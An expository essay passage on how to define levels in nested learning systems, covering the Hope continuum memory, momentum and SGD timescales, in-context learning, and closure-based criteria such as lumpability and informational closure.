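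Behrouz and colleagues compare current language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A model can use what it learned in training and what is in its present context, but nothing passes from the context into the weights. To address this, they propose a continuum memory system, a chain of feed-forward blocks with different update frequencies. Each block adds up its updates over a fixed number of steps, called its chunk size, and then applies the sum. A standard transformer is the special case of one block that never updates.

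In one version, a slower block learns the starting state of the next faster block, which resets to it whenever its own stretch of data ends. This version resembles evolution and learning more closely than the definition of a nested system does, because each animal also starts from inherited conditions and loses what it learned when it dies.

The Hope model places this chain behind a memory that generates its own training targets as it reads. According to Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning*, Hope is a variant of an earlier design called Titans, which had only two levels of parameter updates. Behrouz and colleagues compared Hope with other models of the same size and training data. These are some of the results for models with 1.3 billion weights:

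| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average accuracy on language and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. In a separate comparison, removing the continuum memory from Hope raised its perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04 and lowered its accuracy from 58.1 to 57.3 per cent. The continuum memory therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but other parts of the design matter at least as much.

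The clearest evidence for several frequencies comes from a test in which models learned Manchu and Kalamang from material in their context and then translated phrases into English. A model using ordinary in-context learning did well with one language at a time, but its scores fell sharply when it learned both in sequence. Hope variants with more memory levels lost less, and one with three additional levels almost matched the ordinary model's single-language scores.

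Transformers remained much better than Hope at some kinds of recall. In a test that hid several similar items in a text of 16,000 tokens, a transformer scored 61.4 per cent and Hope scored 14.8. A variant of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8, so the weakness came from replacing attention, not from the continuum memory.

These experiments support using several update frequencies. They don't measure whether a faster block settles before a slower one changes, which the theory of slow manifolds would require. The frequencies may also be close together. Hugging Face's *HOPE*, a page about a small unofficial reproduction, describes blocks that update every one, two and four chunks. Neighbouring periods differ by a factor of 2, as in the list of relaxation times, so there is no wide gap between them.

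With periods of this kind, all the faster blocks also update whenever the slowest one does. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, warn that a model can still lose old knowledge at these moments because no block stays unchanged. They propose a "sleep" phase that copies knowledge from faster blocks into newly activated weights in slower ones before it is lost.

### A slower clock can settle sooner

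Suppose that each block in such a chain contains a single weight w, and that the loss λw²/2 has curvature λ. As before, an ordinary step with learning rate η removes a fraction ηλ of the distance to the minimum. A block with a chunk size of C waits C steps and then removes a fraction Cηλ at once. If ηλ = 0.001, the relaxation times are:

| Steps between updates | Updates per 1,000 steps | Relaxation time, in steps |
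|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 995 |
| 100 | 10 | 949 |
| 500 | 2 | 721 |

The block that updates 500 times less often settles somewhat sooner, because it applies the sum of 500 updates in one large step. The continuum memory system allows lower learning rates for the blocks that update less often, which would lengthen their relaxation times. But the separation in timescales would then come mostly from the learning rates rather than the update schedule.

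A schedule does guarantee that a block stays constant between its updates, so treating the block as fixed for that interval causes no error. No slow manifold can offer that accuracy. The guarantee ends at the next update, which may change the block a lot. In the last row, if w started at 1, its first update would move it to 0.5.

### Momentum as a level

Gradient descent often uses momentum, a running total of recent gradients that smooths the path of the weights. For one weight with the same loss, whose gradient is λw, each step is

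m ← βm + λw

w ← w − ηm

Here β is the share of the old momentum kept at each step, commonly 0.9. Both variables change once per step, and the new w requires the new m, so the tie-break ranks momentum as the faster of the two. Behrouz and colleagues show that momentum is an optimizer in their sense, because its update is a gradient step on an objective that rewards m for matching the current gradient and penalizes it for being large. On their account, gradient descent with momentum always has two levels.

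If w is held fixed, m settles at λw/(1 − β), which is ten times the gradient, with a relaxation time of about 9.5 steps. If m always had that value, w would shrink by a fraction ηλ/(1 − β) per step. At ηλ = 0.0005, w would then have a relaxation time of about 200 steps, roughly 21 times m's.

When both variables move, their decay factors per step are the two solutions of

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0

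With β = 0.9, the result depends on the curvature:

| ηλ | Faster relaxation time, in steps | Slower relaxation time, in steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 9.5 | 1,990 | 209 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 190 | 19 |
| 0.002 | 13 | 37 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 19 | 19 | 1 |

In the last row the solutions are complex numbers, so m and w oscillate and decay together. This happens once ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², or about 0.0026. The relaxation time then stays at 19 steps as the loss gets steeper, until the steps are nearly large enough to make training unstable.

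The same merger occurred at ε = 0.25 in the earlier two-variable example. Here the ratio of the separate relaxation times is roughly ηλ/(1 − β)², which equals 0.26 at the threshold. The values differ slightly because gradient descent moves in steps, while the earlier system moved continuously.

Curvature differs between directions in a network's weight space. With a learning rate of 0.01, ηλ is 0.0005 in a direction with a curvature of 0.05 and 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 1. Momentum is clearly faster than the weights in the first direction and, at the same moment, inseparable from them in the second. The bathtub's tolerances of 10 per cent require a timescale ratio of 22, which restricts a separate momentum level to directions where ηλ is below about 0.0004.

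Nested Learning's count of levels can also change when the dynamics hardly change. If the program updates w with the momentum from the previous step instead of the new one, neither variable's update depends on the other's state at the same step. The tie-break then no longer applies, and both variables belong to one level instead of two. At ηλ = 0.0005 the relaxation times are still about 10 and 189 steps, and the slower one has changed by less than 1 per cent.

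*Nested Learning* contains a measurement closer to relaxation time. Behrouz and colleagues calculate that with β = 0.9 the latest 43 gradients make up about 99 per cent of the momentum, and conclude that momentum loses information about older gradients too quickly for a model that has to keep learning new tasks. They add a second momentum term that updates less often. They also mention optimizers that retain this information for longer by controlling how strongly an extra term responds to new gradients. Raising β to 0.999 would have a similar effect, increasing the relaxation time to about 1,000 steps without changing the update frequency.

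### A fast process that starts again with every text

In-context learning seems to be the clearest case of a fast optimizer inside a slow one. Even in training, the weights change only after the model has processed a batch of texts. We can therefore analyze the fast optimizer with the weights held fixed, without any error, for the duration of one text.

The quasi-steady-state approximation fits less well, because the activations may never settle. Behrouz and colleagues note that a context may contain too little data for the fast parameters to converge, especially if training hasn't yet given them a good starting point. When the text ends, the model discards its activations and starts again with the next text.

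The training loss also includes the error on predictions a model makes before it has adapted. Suppose adaptation removes a model's extra error with a relaxation time of 200 tokens, and each text has 1,000 tokens. Less than 1 per cent of the extra error remains by the last token, but its average over the whole text is 20 per cent of its initial value. Assuming that the model has already adapted leaves out that 20 per cent, which training can reduce, for instance by making the model adapt faster.

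Averaging describes this better. For any fixed set of weights, one can average the gradient over the tokens of many training texts. The weights follow this average closely if they change little while the model processes enough texts to make it reliable. Restarting the model with each text even helps, because the average then can't depend on earlier texts.

This gives a real division into levels during training, as long as the weights change slowly enough. In a very steep direction, a weight can move most of the way to its minimum within a few batches, so it responds to the particular texts in those batches. As with momentum, the division may hold in only some directions of weight space.

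After training, the case for two levels is weaker. If the weights never change, they have no relaxation time, and a disturbance to one of them would last indefinitely. They have no slow motion for a slow manifold to describe. They are fixed conditions, like the thickness of the walls in Simon's building. A model adapting to a prompt is then a single process running under conditions set by training. An ability can still be credited to training or to the prompt, but training is no longer a slower level of the same system.

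Behrouz and colleagues instead treat training as in-context learning with all the training data as its context, and they see no sharp boundary between training and use. This view is reasonable for a model that keeps learning, but for a model with frozen weights it obscures the fact that training has stopped while use continues.

### Weights that change in use

By late 2026 some systems updated their weights after deployment, though this was not usual. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues wrote in June that language models were still "largely static" once deployed. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026, describes designs such as Titans that update some of their parameters while processing a text. The survey places fixed weights and changing memory on a spectrum.

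According to *real time rl for composer*, the coding-software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' interactions with it and produces a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. The outer process therefore continues while people use the model. A request that begins and ends between two checkpoints still runs on fixed weights, so the fast problem remains exact for that request.

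However, the model's behaviour now affects what users do, and their reactions change the next set of weights. Five hours is also only the time between updates. Finding the relaxation time would require knowing how many checkpoints the model needs to adapt to a change in its users' habits. If it needed about 20, the relaxation time would be around four days.

Models can also help change their own weights. SnipVote's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a digest entry on a November paper, reports that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its weights within hours on a single graphics processor. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, while smaller models damaged themselves. If the inner process determines how the outer variables change, we can no longer tell from their relative speeds which one sets the conditions for the other.

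A system can also acquire a slow process while its weights stay fixed. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) proposes an external memory that stores new information in coupled fast and slow variables. In an initial check on a stream of Wikipedia documents, the slow variable was necessary. The slow level of a deployed system may therefore lie outside the network.

### One optimizer with two timescales

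The mismatch can also go the other way, with a single optimizer producing two widely separated timescales. Large networks usually have many more weights than they need to fit their training data, so the settings that fit the data perfectly form a connected valley instead of isolated points. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) examines how stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random part of the data, behaves in such a valley.

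With a small learning rate η, stochastic gradient descent reaches a valley in the loss in on the order of 1/η steps. Random errors in the gradients then keep it bouncing between the valley's sides. This causes a slow drift along the valley floor, which takes on the order of 1/η² steps to cover a substantial distance.

A loss with two weights shows where the drift comes from. Let the loss be h(y)x²/2, where h(y) is always positive. The loss is zero wherever x = 0, so that line is the valley floor, and h(y) is the steepness of the sides at position y. Without noise, gradient descent would bring x to zero and stop. Suppose the gradient noise in x has variance ch(y), which is the form it takes when someone adds random errors to the training labels. Then x keeps moving, and x² averages about ηc/2. The gradient in the y direction is h′(y)x²/2, so one step changes y on average by

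−η²ch′(y)/4

This pushes y towards places where the valley is wider. Replacing x by its average value of zero would remove the drift, as it did in the earlier averaging example.

If h(y) = 1 + y² and c = 1, the relaxation times near y = 0 are:

| Learning rate η | Relaxation time of x, in steps | Relaxation time of y, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |

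The ratio is 2/η, so lowering the learning rate slows both motions but separates their timescales further. Both weights update at every step by the same rule and on the same loss. Nested Learning therefore puts them in one level, but dividing them by relaxation time gives two.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that after a number of steps proportional to 1/η², the distribution of the weights approaches that of a process confined to the valley floor. Earlier work had described the drift only for about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the total movement shrinks to zero as η does. The result requires the loss to curve upward in every direction off the floor, which is normal hyperbolicity applied to a loss. It holds in the limit of small η, so it doesn't determine how small a practical learning rate must be.

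The slow motion can determine what a network learns. Li and colleagues analyse a regression model in which only a small number κ of the d possible inputs matter. Stochastic gradient descent with noisy labels can find the correct solution from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, whereas ordinary gradient descent from a certain kind of large starting point needs a number proportional to d. If 10 of 10,000 inputs matter, that is about 92 examples against 10,000, ignoring constants. The training loss alone would make training look finished before the slow drift had moved the model far toward the correct solution.

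With noisy labels, the drift itself follows gradient descent on the valley's steepness, so one could argue that there are two optimizers after all. Nobody wrote that second objective into the program, but a process might improve something without a designer. The argument depends on the kind of noise, however. Li and colleagues find that if the noise is equally strong in every direction, the weights also wander randomly along the floor. The two timescales remain, but the slow motion no longer simply improves an objective.

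Counting every slow descent as an optimizer would also let in the two metal blocks from the beginning. Their temperatures u and v follow gradient descent exactly, on the function

a(u² + v²)/2 + b(u − v)²/2

where a and b are the same rates of heat loss and exchange as before. The difference between their temperatures settles about 41 times as fast as their sum. This is a cleaner separation than the factor of 19 between momentum and weights at ηλ = 0.0005, although nobody designed the blocks to minimize anything. The same is true of the cubicles and rooms in Simon's building.

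## Could levels be defined by self-contained behaviour instead of speed?

A speed gap is useful mainly because it lets someone predict the slow variables without following the fast ones. A level could be defined by this predictability instead of by speed. A summary variable would then form a level if its own history predicts its future as well as the full detail would. This property is called closure, and the slow variable of the van der Pol oscillator lacks it.

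*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2018) defines levels roughly by self-contained behaviour and reserves "scale" for the resolution at which someone measures. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) likewise uses "emergent levels" as another name for closed summaries.

### The Kemeny–Snell condition

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave an exact test for Markov chains whose states are sorted into groups. Such a chain is lumpable if, for any two groups, every state in the first has the same probability of moving into the second at the next step. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own, whatever the starting probabilities.

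Their example, which Atay and colleagues repeat, is the weather in the Land of Oz. There are never two sunny days in a row, and rain and snow are equally likely after a sunny day. After a day of rain or snow, the same weather continues with probability 1/2, and each of the other two kinds follows with probability 1/4. The chance of sun is therefore the same after rain as after snow, so someone who only wants to forecast sun can merge the two into "bad weather" without making the forecast less accurate.

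This chain has no timescale separation, because any imbalance between rain and snow and any departure of sunshine from its long-run share both shrink to a quarter of their size each day. The sunshine departure also changes sign each day.

The nearly decomposable chain of two pairs narrowly fails the same test, because state 2 moves to the other pair with probability 0.02 while state 1 can't move there.

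### A summary that is faster than its details

Now take four states in two pairs with different links. At each step the system stays where it is with probability 0.5, moves to its partner with probability 0.1, and moves to each of the two states in the other pair with probability 0.2. Every state therefore has a 0.4 chance of leaving its pair, so the chain is exactly lumpable.

The imbalance between the pairs shrinks by a factor of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at each step. The difference between two partners shrinks by a factor of only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Their relaxation times are about 0.6 and 1.1 steps. If the system starts in state 1, the probabilities develop like this:

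| Step | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | First pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 0.220 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.504 |

By step 3 the two pairs are almost even, while state 1 is still well ahead of state 2, so the summary has settled before the detail beneath it. The links between pairs are twice as strong as the links within them, which is the opposite of what near-decomposability requires. Closure therefore doesn't require slowness or weak coupling.

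### Closure in bits

Most summaries are not exactly closed, so it helps to measure how far they fall short. Atay and colleagues use the quantity

I(Y′; X | Y)

where X is the full present state, Y is the present value of the summary and Y′ is its next value. This is the average number of bits that the detail would add to the forecast of someone who already knows the summary. If it is zero, the summary is informationally closed. For the two four-state chains, once they have reached long-run equilibrium, the values are:

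| Chain | Relaxation time of the pair variable, in steps | Bits the present pair gives about the next pair | Bits the detail would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly decomposable | 51 | 0.919 | 0.010 |
| Fast summary | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0 |

In the second chain closure is perfect, but knowing the current pair helps little in predicting the next one. A guess that the system will stay in its pair is right 60 per cent of the time, and more detail would not improve it. In the first chain the same guess is right 99 per cent of the time, although more detail would remove about an eighth of the remaining uncertainty.

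*Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) uses the whole past instead of the present alone. It calls a summary dynamically independent if the system's detailed past adds nothing to what the summary's own past predicts about its future. Transfer entropy measures how many bits the detailed past adds, and relabelling a variable's values reversibly does not change it. Taking a cube root is one such relabelling, but it can change relaxation rates. However, transfer entropy does not work for deterministic differential equations, the subject of Tikhonov's and Fenichel's theorems. Barnett and Seth can still define exact closure for these equations, but have no obvious measure of near-closure.

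Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare a closed summary to software, which follows its own rules regardless of what individual electrons do. To build the smallest model that predicts a process, they group all pasts that lead to the same forecast. A summary is computationally closed if its smallest model is a coarser version of the full system's smallest model.

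They prove that any informationally closed summary of the present state is also computationally closed, but the reverse is false. In one of their chains, states 1 and 3 always lead to the pair {1, 2}, and states 2 and 4 always lead to {3, 4}, with equal chances within the pair. The sequence of pairs alone looks like tosses of a fair coin. Its smallest model has a single state, so the pair variable is computationally closed. Yet anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next pair with certainty, so the pair variable is not informationally closed, and computational closure alone is too weak to define a level.

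### Where closure comes from

A speed gap makes a summary nearly closed because the fast detail soon stops depending on where it started. In the nearly decomposable chain, knowing whether the system is in state 1 or state 2 helps predict the next step, but it adds only about 0.00007 bits to a forecast 50 steps ahead, less than a ten-thousandth of the remaining uncertainty.

The mathematics of fast and slow variables explains the closure and gives the range of forecasts for which it holds. It can also reveal a failure in advance. If someone recorded the van der Pol oscillator only while it was on its right-hand branch, the slow variable would look closed, and no measurement of closure in those data would warn of the jump. The equation for the critical manifold shows where the jump will occur.

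Barnett and Seth discuss work by Allefeld and colleagues, who looked for long-lasting brain states that form a Markov chain. Barnett and Seth think this link between slowness and closure deserves further study in connection with dynamical independence.

Speed doesn't guarantee closure, though. The one-variable model of the enzyme reaction misjudged fluctuations by up to a third at any speed ratio. Measurements of speed can also miss a failure of closure. Casamayor Pujol and colleagues analyse jobs that pass through two servers in turn. The total number of jobs is not closed, because it can fall only while the second server has work to do. If the total were a Markov chain, short forecasts would combine exactly into longer ones, but in their example the combined forecasts are off by 3.7 per cent. The usual check in protein modelling, whether relaxation times stay constant as the lag time grows,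 barely detects the problem, because the longest relaxation time moves only from 9.0 to 9.2 when the lag becomes eight times as long.

Symmetry is another source of closure. Atay and colleagues show that one can merge states if swapping them leaves all transition probabilities unchanged, as with rain and snow. Rosas and colleagues describe a gas whose molecules hop at random between two chambers. The molecules are interchangeable, so the number in each chamber is exactly closed. This number and the position of a single molecule take equally long to become unpredictable, so they don't differ in speed.

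The closure is lost when the symmetry is broken. Atay and colleagues simulate 100 people who copy one another's opinions, in two communities of 50 with weaker ties between them. The total number of people who hold an opinion is not closed, but the pair of counts, one for each community, is.

A third source matters more for nested optimizers, which is that the inner process often starts again. Suppose plain stochastic gradient descent draws each batch of texts independently, and someone records the weights just after every update. The next weights depend only on the present ones and on texts that the program has yet to draw. A record of past activations can't improve the forecast, so the weights are exactly closed at any learning rate. This includes the steep directions in which the speed criterion finds no clear gap. (With momentum, the summary has to include the momentum too.)

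Evolution is also self-contained if only genes pass from one generation to the next and the environment stays the same. Given the genotypes of newborn animals, a full record of what earlier generations learned would not improve a prediction of the next generation's genotypes. This is true even if learning takes a whole lifetime. With culture, genotypes are no longer enough, because what parents learned also affects how their offspring fare.

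### Too many closed summaries

Closure largely fails the first of the four tests, which requires a definite division. A constant is closed because it predicts itself perfectly, and so is pure noise, because no detail from the past helps to predict it. If a system contains two copies of the same process, each copy is a separate closed summary. Rosas and colleagues handle these cases by comparing the summaries' smallest models. A noise variable has the same one-state model as a constant, and two copies of a process share a model, so duplicates are counted once.

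Self-contained behaviour is not enough to define levels in linear systems, because too many summaries of the system are self-contained. The sum of the two metal blocks' temperatures decays at its own rate, regardless of anything else, and so does the difference. Both are exactly closed, and only their speeds distinguish them. A linear system with ten variables and ten different real decay rates has ten such combinations, and keeping any subset of them gives a closed summary. There are 1,022 of these subsets, excluding the empty one and the full system.

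Barnett and Seth reach a similar conclusion for noisy linear systems in which the next state depends only on the present one. They expect closed summaries of every size, provided the equations have real solutions. If the next state also depends on earlier ones, they expect none except by coincidence. But closed summaries reappear if the modeller redefines the present state to include those earlier values, so the number of closed summaries depends partly on what the modeller includes in a state.

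Approximate closure needs a tolerance, just as a speed gap does. Barnett and Seth suggest that a dependence could count as small if it is statistically insignificant. A level might then vanish when someone collects more data, because smaller dependences become detectable. The forecast length must also be chosen. If knowing the detail may remove at most 1 per cent of the remaining uncertainty, the nearly decomposable chain has a pair level for 50-step forecasts but not for one-step forecasts. The meaning of closure is also partly open, since *Object oriented models vs. data analysis* (2015) lists four versions that differ for random systems.

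Closure also doesn't distinguish optimizers from other systems. The gas doesn't improve anything, but its summary is exactly closed. Rosas and colleagues also examine a Hopfield network, a model of memory in which simulated neurons settle into a stored pattern. Measures of how well the neurons' activity matches each stored pattern form a closed summary. The network looks more like an optimizer than the gas does, because its match with one pattern typically improves, but both pass the closure test.

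### What each criterion adds

Closure is a more direct test than speed of whether one can study a process alone. Unlike speed, it also depends on which process influences which. Barnett and Seth simulated nine variables in three groups, with the first group influencing the second and the second influencing the third. They found only two exactly closed summaries, the first group alone and the first two groups together. An outer optimizer that receives no feedback is also closed at any speed, while the inner one usually is not. Barnett and Seth's definition can accommodate the inner optimizer by treating part of the system as a known environment, so a model reading a prompt can be closed given its weights.

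Speed is the better criterion for choosing among closed summaries. In the two-variable example with an exact threshold, two combinations of x and y are closed when ε is below 0.25, but only the slower one is much use for long forecasts. Above 0.25, both disappear along with the slow manifold, so the two criteria give the same exact boundary in this example.

A modeller can combine the two criteria by finding the closed summaries first and then looking for a gap in their relaxation times. For the metal blocks, this gives the right answer without anyone having to guess the variables. But agreement between the two criteria is only modest evidence that a level is robust in Wimsatt's sense, because a speed gap is itself a cause of closure. The modeller also has to choose two tolerances instead of one.

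The purpose of the description still matters too. Casamayor Pujol and colleagues prove that the coarsest adequate aggregate for their computer systems follows from the controls that an operator declares, but someone has to declare those controls. For an operator who adjusts only the rate at which jobs arrive, the total number of jobs predicts the average response to a small change exactly, even though that total is not closed. An operator who also adjusts the first server's speed needs to know how many jobs are waiting at that server.

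The criteria conflict most clearly over network weights in steep directions. One can forecast these weights without any record of past activations, so they satisfy closure, but they don't form a level if a speed gap is also required. Requiring closure alone would count them as a level, but it would also admit the pair variable that is barely more predictable than a coin toss.
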